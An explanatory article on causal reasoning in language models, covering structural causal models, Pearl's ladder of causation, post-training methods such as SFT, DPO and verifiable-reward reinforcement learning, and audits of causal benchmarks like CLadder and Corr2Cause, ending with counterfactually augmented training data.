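# Teaching causal reasoning to language models with counterfactual pairs and verifiable rewards

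## Causal models, counterfactuals and how language models are trained

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease, how a higher price would affect sales, or whether a patient who died would have lived on another treatment. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many such questions but often get them wrong, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups tried to train them directly in this skill. They gave models questions with known answers. Some questions came in matched pairs that differ in a single causal detail, some came with worked solutions, and others came with only a program to mark the final answer right or wrong. This work combines a mathematical theory of cause and effect with methods for further training a language model after it has learned to predict text.

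### Structural causal models

The theory comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its central object is the structural causal model: a set of variables, with a function for each one that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write such a model as four items. U is the set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is the set of variables that the model explains. F holds one function per variable in V, and P(U) is a probability distribution over the background. Each function has the form

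vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ are the direct causes of the variable, its "parents", and uᵢ is its noise. The arrow matters. Pearl, in *The Mathematics of Causal Inference*, treats each function as a physical process that assigns a value, and a process runs one way: air pressure moves the needle of a barometer, but bending the needle leaves the weather alone.

Chance enters only through the background variables U. Once their values are fixed, so is everything else, which makes it possible to compute what would have happened in a particular case. Many training sets also keep these noise terms independent of one another. For example, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, build models of ten yes-or-no variables with no loops and separate noise for each variable. Bareinboim and colleagues also allow variables to share noise, which is one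 way to represent an unmeasured common cause.

The causal graph of a structural model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows which variables influence which others, but not how their values are calculated. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review, presents structural models alongside two other formalisms, potential outcomes and causal graphs.

### Seeing and doing

Pearl's ladder of causation sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association (seeing) concern how likely Y is among the cases where X happens to be x. Questions of intervention (doing) concern how likely Y would be if someone set X to x. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case already observed if X had been different. "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention, while "I took an aspirin and my headache went; would it have gone anyway?"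 is a counterfactual question.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the distribution of the noise unchanged, so X no longer responds to its usual causes. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference between intervening and observing with two hidden dice. An observer learns only their sum and difference. The chance that the difference is zero is 1/6. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice must show one, so the chance becomes 1. If the observer instead intervenes by reporting the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the chance stays at 1/6, because the report doesn't affect the dice.

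In practice, seeing and doing often come apart because of a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Take a disease that is severe in half of all patients (Z = 1) and mild in the rest (Z = 0). Doctors give a drug (X = 1) to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The probability of recovery (Y = 1) depends on both severity and treatment:

| | Drug (X = 1) | No drug (X = 0) |
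|---|---|---|
| Severe (Z = 1) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mild (Z = 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The drug adds 0.10 to the chance of recovery in each row. In a group of 1,000 patients, 500 take the drug. Of these, 400 are severe cases, of whom 160 recover, and 100 are mild cases, of whom 90 recover, so the overall recovery rate is 250/500 = 0.50. Of the 500 who don't take it, 100 are severe cases, of whom 30 recover, and 400 are mild cases, of whom 320 recover, so the rate is 350/500 = 0.70. If severity is ignored, the observed difference is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. The drug looks harmful because most of the patients who take it are severe cases, who are less likely to recover with or without it.

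The backdoor adjustment formula corrects for this:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

It takes the recovery rate within each severity group and weights the groups by their share of all patients:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55

The effect of intervening is therefore +0.10. This calculation differs from the raw comparison only in its weights. The raw comparison gave severe cases a weight of 0.8 among the treated and 0.2 among the untreated, so it compared two different mixtures of patients.

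The formula is named after the graph's back-door paths, which are paths between X and Y that begin with an arrow pointing into X. Here the back-door path is X ← Z → Y. Such paths carry correlation that X does not cause. Under Pearl's criterion, a set of variables is suitable for adjustment if none of them is downstream of X and together they block every back-door path. Adjusting for more variables is not always safer, because a path is already blocked at any variable where two of its arrows meet head to head, and adjusting for that variable can open the path.

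All this requires knowing the causal graph, which the patient records do not contain. Suppose every number above stayed the same, but Z were a side effect of the drug instead of the severity of the disease, and the drug and the outcome had no common cause. Z would then be downstream of X, so there would be nothing to adjust for and −0.20 would be the true effect.

The error can also make a harmful treatment look helpful. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. The survival rate is 0.74 among people who took the drug and 0.32 among those who did not, but it would be 0.25 if everyone took it and 0.40 if nobody did.

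### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual question starts from a particular case whose outcome is known. Answering it takes three steps. The first is to infer the hidden state of the case from what happened (abduction). The second is to change the one thing the question asks about (intervention). The third is to run the causal model forward with the hidden state held fixed (prediction).

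A short program, simplified from an example in *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025), can show this. The program takes an input x and draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8, with each value equally likely. If r is below 5, it returns x + r; otherwise it returns x times r. Someone ran it with x = 20 and got 23. What would the output have been with x = 10?

| Hidden r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
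|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when x = 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Output when x = 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Only r = 3 gives 23 in the upper row, so abduction gives r = 3. The intervention sets x to 10 and keeps r at 3, and prediction gives 10 + 3 = 13. The interventional question is about a fresh run with x = 10, in which the program would draw r again, so its answer is a probability of 1/7 for each of the seven outputs in the lower row. Inferring r by abduction narrows those seven outputs to 13.

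Abduction can leave more than one possible value of r. Suppose the program returns the remainder after dividing its result by 7, and the run with x = 20 gave 2. Then r could be 3 or 5, because the results would be 23 and 100, which both leave a remainder of 2. With x = 10, the results would be 13 and 50, so the correct answer is that the program could have returned either 6 or 1. Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately include such remainders in their training programs because real observations also tend to fit more than one hidden state.

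In general, abduction updates a probability distribution from P(u) to P(u | evidence). In the blood-pressure drug example, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, because someone who died untreated was almost certainly not resistant. Among untreated patients who lived, only about 11% would have survived taking it. Giving everyone the drug would do great harm, but the doctors were choosing their patients well.

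No experiment could have measured those two figures directly, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. Trial results may not determine them indirectly either. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment might do nothing for anyone, or it might save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. The trial data would look the same, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without the treatment in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level of the ladder leave some questions at higher levels undetermined. Added assumptions can make such questions answerable, as the graph did in the adjustment example.

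The ladder ranks questions by the knowledge they need, not by how hard they are to calculate. Lu and colleagues include the complete structural model in the question, with its functions and probabilities. Association then usually takes more work than intervention, because an observation requires revising the probabilities of everything upstream, whereas an intervention just fixes a value. Counterfactual questions require both kinds of work. This kind of test measures whether a language model can carry out a causal calculation, but provides little evidence about whether it could discover the causes itself.

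### How a language model learns

A language model generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text, and repeating the process. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) distinguishes pre-training from post-training. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to reduce its prediction errors on a huge collection of text. Post-training adjusts them further for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or solving a kind of problem. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Lu and colleagues trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, while GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion.

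A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. These steps can improve the answer because they become part of the input for the tokens that follow. In one experiment that Türkoğlu reviews, prompts containing worked examples raised a 540-billion-parameter model's score from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A readable trace may still contain errors. Whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, is a separate question.

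In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts post-training methods largely by what judges the model's responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples, and nothing judges its responses. In preference training, the judge is a model trained on comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** starts from a set of prompts x, each with a response y, and raises the probability that the model produces those responses. *Select and Improve* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

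Σ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model π assigns to response y after prompt x, and the sum runs over the training examples. The response can be a bare answer or a full worked solution, and studies that compare SFT with other methods differ on this point. In the main experiments of Lu and colleagues, SFT teaches the model to give the answer at once. Vashishtha and colleagues train on reasoning traces from a stronger model, a practice known as distillation.

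**Preference training** uses comparisons. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, which needs no separate reward network and no reinforcement learning. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and training maximises the average of

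log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π₀ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely the new model is to give a response than the reference model is. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely training keeps the new model to the reference. In effect, DPO makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. It trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not use new responses from the model.

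**Reinforcement learning** does use them. The model produces its own responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the notation of *Select and Improve*, the quantity to maximise is

Σ E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and E is the average over the model's own attempts. Nobody has to supply a solution. The price is that every route to the right answer earns the same reward, a lucky guess included. There is also a difficulty at the start: if none of the attempts succeeds, the reward is zero throughout and training has nothing to build on, which Verma calls the cold-start problem.

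In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by comparing the model's answer with a known correct one. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a version of human-feedback training that replaces the learned judge with a checking function. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Türkoğlu also describes, was trained this way without initial supervised fine-tuning. It was rewarded only for correct answers and proper format, and its accuracy on a 2024 math competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The causal studies mostly use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question.

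Developers often run these methods one after another. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of a modern training recipe. Commercial developers go through many such rounds and, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), have not published the full details for their most complex models. Controlled comparisons of training methods therefore depend heavily on open models, which outside researchers can train themselves.

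Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) prepared the same causal questions for each kind of training in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* One sample is set in an invented world where traffic congestion affects something called "appearance". Appearance is high with probability 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The model must say whether, in cases where congestion was low, high appearance would have been more likely had congestion been high. It must also give the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.3847.

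For SFT, Chen and colleagues gave a large model, DeepSeek-R1, a symbolic solution to each question, had it rewrite the steps in natural prose, and trained on the result. For DPO, they paired that text with an incorrect solution the same model had written without guidance. If the model never got the question wrong, they picked a solution that was wordy, skipped steps or departed from the standard solution. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the question and the final answer.

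The answer key for this sample gives "Yes" and 0.3847. The number is right, but the answer to the question as worded should be "No", because high congestion lowers the probability of high appearance from 0.44 to 0.05. A checking program rewards answers that match its key, even when the key is wrong.

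## Which questions really require causal reasoning

A model can answer a causal question correctly without reasoning about causes, by recalling a fact from its training text or reading the answer off a correlation. In the drug example above, the same numbers gave an effect of +0.10 when Z was the severity of the disease and −0.20 when Z was a side effect. A model that compares raw recovery rates gives −0.20 both times, and a model that relies on the general knowledge that drugs help sick people gives a positive answer both times. To get both right, a model has to use the causal graph. Causal reasoning means working out the answer from a causal structure, so that the answer changes when the structure changes in a way that matters.

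In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) classify questions about statistical correlations as recall and questions about interventions and counterfactuals as reasoning. They found that a small model, Phi-3 Mini, made far more errors on a counterfactual question than on the matching factual one. But the type of question is only a rough guide to how a model answers it. A model can also recall the results of interventions, because books report them, and some questions worded as counterfactuals need no counterfactual reasoning.

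### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models "cannot be causal" and that their correct answers are recitation. The argument has five steps:

1. A language model learns from text, not from measurements of the world.
2. It has no explicit causal assumptions built in, such as the functions of a structural causal model.
3. By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, observational data cannot settle causal questions without such assumptions.
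4. A language model therefore cannot infer causes from its training data.
5. Training text does contain statements of causal fact, and these correlate with the matching questions. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it has picked up that correlation.

Zečević and colleagues use altitude and temperature as their main example. A researcher could use readings from many mountains to infer that altitude lowers temperature, whereas a model can learn that sentence from Wikipedia. Both give the same answer, but Zečević and colleagues count only the researcher's inference as understanding.

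To make the fifth step precise, they define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, plausibly because wealth increases both. Someone who reads the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates can conclude, from observing this text alone, that intervening by handing out chocolate would produce no extra laureates.

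This explanation weakens the fourth step. The theorem applies to observational data without causal assumptions, but ordinary text is full of causal assumptions and reports of experiments. Zečević and colleagues describe this as a loophole. That leaves their conjecture that recitation explains every correct answer, which they have not proved. To prove it, they would have to identify the meta model behind the training text and show that the causal fact was the best answer by the training objective, and they consider both nearly infeasible. Their experiments tested only whether models repeat causal facts, and the older models often didn't. On 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 got 45% right. GPT-4 got them all right, although an earlier version of the study was online before GPT-4 was trained.

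The usual way to rule out recall is to ask about invented worlds, since no model can have read that Quab causes Blaong. Zečević and colleagues tried six questions with such words, and GPT-3 got none right while GPT-4 got all six. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, using CLadder, a set of yes-or-no causal questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on ordinary questions, 94.1% on questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense. A model that recited causal facts should have done worse on the last two. However, a model can also learn how a test's questions are put together, and inventing the words doesn't prevent that.

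The second step of the argument has a separate problem, because a network can learn a causal calculation that nobody built into it. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of number pairs. In each sequence the pairs follow y = βx + u, where β varies between sequences and each pair has its own noise u. The model must predict what y would have been for one of the pairs if its x had been x′. The right answer keeps that pair's noise:

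y′ = βx′ + (y − βx)

Given enough pairs to estimate β, a 12-layer model came close to the lowest possible error on new sequences. It could not have memorised the answers, because each new sequence had its own β and noise. The result is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, since the training data included the correct counterfactual answers. It also concerns one simple equation, which is very different from a question in prose.

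Zečević and colleagues expect fine-tuning to make no essential difference, because the model would still exploit correlations among the causal facts in its new training data. Testing that claim requires questions whose structure differs from anything in training.

### Four meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | What changes | Example |
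|---|---|---|
| Pearl's third level | One fact about a case already observed | This patient died untreated. Would the drug have saved her? |
| Edited input | The text that the model receives | Swap "he" for "she" in a reference letter and compare the model's ratings |
| Premise contrary to known fact | A rule or fact that the model has learned | Add 27 and 62 in base 9 |
| Edited reasoning trace | A step in the model's written reasoning | Insert a wrong diagnosis halfway through and see whether the final answer follows it |

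Only Pearl's sense involves inferring the hidden state of a particular case. In the arithmetic example, which comes from an earlier study that Vashishtha and colleagues discuss, the answer changes from 89 to 100. In causal terms, the task is just the intervention do(base = 9), which requires no inference about the past. A model that reverts to base 10 has failed to apply an unfamiliar rule.

Researchers studying bias and robustness often edit inputs to find out which words affect a model's output. Edited traces test faithfulness. For example, *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that alters a model's reasoning partway through and checks whether the rest of the response changes accordingly. A model could do well in any one of these senses and badly in the others, so anyone who claims that training improved "counterfactual reasoning" needs to specify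 which sense they mean.

### Revealing or concealing the hidden variable

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that even tests aimed at Pearl's third level often miss it. In the earlier example of a short program, the solver had to infer the hidden number r from the output. If the question states that r was 3, the solver can ignore that output and run the program with x = 10 and r = 3. The question is then interventional, even though it is still worded as "what would the output have been". According to Vashishtha and colleagues, many published tests reveal all the hidden information in this way and so overestimate how well models handle counterfactuals. They concede that many of these studies were about robustness or bias and were not presented as tests of counterfactuals in the causal sense.

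The objection also applies to Hüyük and colleagues' questions, which describe the full context of each case. Once the context is known, the "counterfactual" outcome follows from changing the cause and calculating forward. Such questions can still test causal reasoning, but at the second level of the ladder.

To measure the difference, Vashishtha and colleagues wrote each problem in two versions that differ only in whether the hidden value is revealed. In one problem, catering trays for an office lunch cost $68 each, less a 14% discount, plus a service fee per tray. The total for 6 trays is $353.88, and the task is to find what it would have been for 11.

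When the fee is hidden, the solver has to work it out from the first total. Six trays at the discounted price cost $350.88, which leaves $3.00 of that total for fees, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78. The other version gives the $0.50 fee, so the solver can ignore the first total.

| Model | Fee revealed | Fee concealed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% |
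| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 39.0% |

These scores cover the whole set of word problems. Hiding information lowered scores more on programs, by 25 to 40 percentage points for strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The drop depended heavily on the program. With three hidden inputs, o4-mini gave the complete correct answer only 42% of the time, compared with 90% for programs with a single hidden input and long chains of if–else branches.

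Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the losses to abduction, and the failed solutions they read support this. However, the concealed versions are also harder in other ways. They take more calculation, and when several hidden values fit the observation, a model has to list every possible output to get full marks. When the value is revealed, there is only one output to find. The drop of 25 to 40 points therefore reflects both the difficulty of inferring a hidden state and that of solving a longer problem.

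### Causally naive questions

A question can also be easier than its wording suggests when nothing has been revealed. Dai and colleagues call a question "causally naive" if it belongs to one level of the ladder but a calculation from a lower level gives the same answer. For example, if doctors assigned a drug by coin toss, the effect of giving it would equal the observed difference between treated and untreated patients, so a model could answer correctly without using the concept of an intervention.

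To detect naive intervention questions, they use a rule from do-calculus, Pearl's method for converting expressions that contain do(…) into expressions that don't. Delete every arrow that leaves the treatment X. If this blocks every path between X and the outcome Y, given the evidence e in the question, then

P(Y | do(X = x), e) = P(Y | X = x, e)

Deleting those arrows removes X's own influence on Y, so any remaining connection must come from somewhere else, such as a confounder. If no connection remains, seeing X = x and setting X = x give the same probabilities for Y.

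One of their examples, with the variables relabelled, has the arrows A → B, A → C, B → C, B → D and B → E. A question about the effect of B on E is naive, because nothing connects B to E once the arrows out of B are removed. For the effect of B on C, the path B ← A → C remains open after the same removal, so the correct calculation has to adjust for A.

A question about what would have happened given some evidence requires abduction if any of that evidence lies downstream of the treatment. Suppose we ask whether a patient with a severe case of the disease would have recovered with the drug. Severity comes before treatment, so the answer is an interventional quantity, the recovery rate among severe cases if all of them took the drug. If we also know that she went untreated and died, her death is evidence about her hidden state, and the solver needs abduction to infer that state.

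Dai and colleagues sampled questions freely from random causal graphs and found that 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions were naive, though the rate varied widely by question type. The last two columns show how often Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| What the question concerns | Naive | Accuracy, naive | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|
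| Average effect of a treatment | 73.5% | 48.6% | 17.8% |
| Average effect within a subgroup | 82.3% | 32.8% | 7.3% |
| Effect among those who took the treatment | 73.5% | 46.5% | 6.0% |
| What would have happened, given some evidence | 35.6% | 44.0% | 12.1% |
| Whether data could determine the effect at all | 45.2% | 46.7% | 47.7% |
| Whether the outcome needed the cause | 0% | – | 18.5% |

Questions of the last type are never naive, because they start from an outcome that has already happened. For most of the other types, a test made of freely sampled questions would overstate the model's ability. On questions about the effect among the treated, Qwen3-8B appears to do moderately well when the question is naive and very poorly otherwise.

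The 57.9% figure applies to one way of generating questions. The graphs had 3 to 10 yes-or-no variables with at most two direct causes each, and denser graphs would contain more confounding. The test for evidence-based counterfactuals also misses some shortcuts, so the true rate for these graphs could be higher. Naive questions are still legitimate, since a careful reasoner should notice when no adjustment is necessary, but we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model noticed. Dai and colleagues reduced the share of naive questions to 37.9% in UniCo, the data set they built for training.

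### What CLadder and Corr2Cause ask

Two older tests appear in many of the training studies. CLadder, released in 2023, has about 10,000 questions covering all three levels of the ladder. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program generated the questions by taking a causal graph and a query, computing the answer, and turning the problem into English. The variables are binary, and the graphs include common patterns such as confounding and mediation. A typical item states which variables directly affect which, gives a few probabilities, and ends with a yes-or-no question. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a model has to extract the causal relations from the text and then apply the right inference.

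Dai and colleagues checked 50 of the items by hand and judged 8 faulty: 2 lacked necessary information, 5 were ambiguous and 1 had the wrong answer. In the item with the wrong answer, 52% of people are "zuph", and "uvzi" has a probability of 58% among them and 23% among everyone else. The overall probability of uvzi is therefore 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, but the answer key marks it as more likely than not.

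The audit is wrong about one of the two items it lists as lacking information. In that item, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. Dai and colleagues object that the item gives no probabilities for yupt. But the graph contains no other route from jyka to kwox, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect, which is zero, and the answer key's "No" is correct. Even if all 8 verdicts were correct, a sample of 50 would be compatible with a fault rate anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

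Scores on CLadder have risen quickly. On newly generated questions, Clarke and colleagues measured 55.5% for GPT-3.5, 71.0% for GPT-4, 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning and 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. They doubt that the high scores reflect causal reasoning. Many questions about average effects give two conditional probabilities first, and comparing those two almost always gives the answer, even when the question contains as many as seven numbers. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, the first and last probabilities and the presence of words like "increase", and it scored 86.8%.

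When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the causal graph from CLadder's questions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models still scored well above chance when the researchers removed all the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate. The researchers conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training data.

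The deletions show that most CLadder questions can be answered without the graph, but they don't show that models ignore the graph when they have it. Two of the detailed results fit poorly with pattern learning. On the counterfactual questions that state fixed rules instead of probabilities, the random forest did no better than guessing, at 48.6%, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. Questions about collider bias have the easiest pattern, since the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect". The random forest got every one right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored only 69.7%, although a model that had learned the test's patterns should have found these questions trivial.

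Clarke and colleagues also report that leading models scored close to 50% on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual questions, and take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over. The evidence is shaky, because they measured 50.4% for the open model Olmo-3-7B, but Dai and colleagues measured 58.2% for the same model and 67.6% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Clarke and colleagues also asked the commercial models for one-word answers, and some CounterBench questions depend on an unstated convention about what "causes" means.

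Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on CLadder questions paired with answers alone. The models' accuracy started at 52% to 64%, passed 80% after 2,000 examples and passed 94% after 16,000. The 3-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as the 32-billion one, which the researchers consider a sign of shallow learning. A large gain on questions from the same generator as the training data is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

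Corr2Cause works in the opposite direction, from given correlations to the causal claims that follow from them. It contains more than 200,000 items. According to *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), which introduced the test, a claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden common causes, the only graph that fits is A → C ← B, so "A causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three are correlated, but A and B become independent once C is known. Three graphs fit this pattern: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. In two of them A does not cause C, so the same claim is invalid.

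This is much harder for open models than CLadder. Dai and colleagues scored it with F1, which rewards a model for finding the valid claims and penalises it for accepting invalid ones. Qwen3-4B scored 32.3 out of 100, and Qwen3-32B, with eight times as many parameters, scored only 34.5. On CLadder, the same two models got 71.2% and 82.3% of the answers right.

Part of the difficulty seems to be finding a procedure. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) split each problem into a fixed series of smaller questions. These follow the PC algorithm, a standard method that removes links between independent variables and then works out the direction of the remaining links. Without any training, this improved the results of all five models they tested, and the gains held up when they renamed the variables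 or reworded the claims.

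## Contrastive counterfactual pairs and what they can teach

A contrastive counterfactual pair is two training items that match except for one causally relevant change, with answers that show what the change does. Suppose a study of many thousands of patients finds that 50% of those who took a drug recovered, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Do these figures alone show that the drug lowers the chance of recovery? That depends on how patients came to take it:

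| Who or what decided | Do the figures alone show harm? |
|---|---|
| Doctors | No |
| A coin toss | Yes |
| The patients themselves | No |
| A random number generator | Yes |

The percentages are the same as in the first drug example, where doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases and it actually raised the recovery rate by 10 points. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, the severe cases would have been spread evenly over both groups, so a gap of 20 points would have to come from the drug.

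Replacing the doctors with a coin toss reverses the right answer, while then replacing the coin toss with a random number generator changes the text but should not change the answer. A pair can also be a good and a bad solution to the same question. In the version with doctors, a good solution points out that sicker patients may have been more likely to get the drug, while a bad one subtracts 70 from 50 and concludes that the drug does harm. Preference training uses pairs of this kind, such as Chen and colleagues' correct and incorrect solutions.

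"Counterfactual" here usually means only that someone edited the text. The drug question is about an intervention, which is on the second level of Pearl's ladder. But an edit can also change a question on the third level. In the catering problem, raising the first bill from $353.88 to $356.88 raises the hidden fee from $0.50 to $1.00 per tray, so the correct answer for 11 trays rises from $648.78 to $654.28. A model has to infer the fee to get both versions right.

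### Why pairs should help

Any feature that both members of an answer-flipping pair share appears once with each answer, so it can't predict which answer is right. In the drug pair, this applies to the disease, the two percentages and the general knowledge that drugs help sick people, which leaves the edit as the only useful information.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses this effect to remove known shortcuts from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The method finds two-word phrases that occur unusually often with one label. A language model then rewrites some of the examples containing them so that a different label becomes correct. Each phrase then appears under both labels within a pair. It is evenly balanced between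 them only among the paired examples, since any unpaired ones still favour the old label.

Pairs also allow stricter scoring. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, count a model as consistent on a group of near-identical items only if it answers all of them correctly. If the two items in a pair have different right answers, a model that ignores the edit gives the same answer to both, so it scores 50% per item and 0% per pair. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions also scores 50% per item, but 25% per pair.

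Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out how far accuracy per item determines accuracy per pair. If a model gets a answers right on n pairs, the number of fully correct pairs c must satisfy

max(0, a − n) ≤ c ≤ a/2

A model with 80% accuracy per item can have a pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both items correct) anywhere from 60% to 80%. On 100 pairs, it gets 40 of the 200 items wrong. If those mistakes are all in different pairs, 60 pairs are fully correct, and if they are concentrated in 20 pairs, 80 are. Mistakes scattered at random would give a pair accuracy of about 64%.

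Johnson and Marasović recommend comparing a model's pair accuracy with this chance level. Among the results they re-analysed, a program that analyses sentence grammar got 55.3% of items right but only 17.3% of pairs, below the roughly 31% that scattered mistakes would have given. A reading-comprehension model got only 40.1% of items right but 17.6% of pairs, slightly above its chance level of 16%. The chance level assumes all items are equally hard, which is rarely true.

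### Counterfactually augmented data

Training on edited pairs of text goes back to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to edit texts instead of labelling them. For film reviews, the workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. The edits produced 2,440 pairs of reviews. For natural language inference, the workers edited the first sentence and, separately, the second to fit each of the two other labels, which gave four revisions for each of 2,266 examples. Collecting both datasets cost about $10,800.

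Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on different mixtures of original and revised reviews. The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine, which here weighs only individual words, and of BERT, an early pre-trained language model.

| Training reviews | Word-based: originals | Word-based: revised | BERT: originals | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
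| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-based classifier had learned that "romantic" signals a good review and "horror" a bad one. Because these words don't express an opinion, the workers never edited them, so in the combined data they appeared equally with both labels and stopped being predictive. Compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, training on the same number of reviews in pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.4 points on original reviews and raised it by 33 points on revised ones. BERT, which had relied less on such words, gained 9 points on revised reviews.

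These gains come partly from familiarity, because the same workers revised the training and test reviews under the same instructions. Text from other sources is a better test, and there training on pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

Training on counterfactual pairs also reduced a well-known shortcut in natural language inference, which is guessing the label from the second sentence alone. The task should be impossible without the first sentence, but a classifier that saw only the second got 60.2% of ordinary examples right after training on 8,300 originals. When it was trained on the same number of examples from a mix of originals and counterfactuals, it got 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

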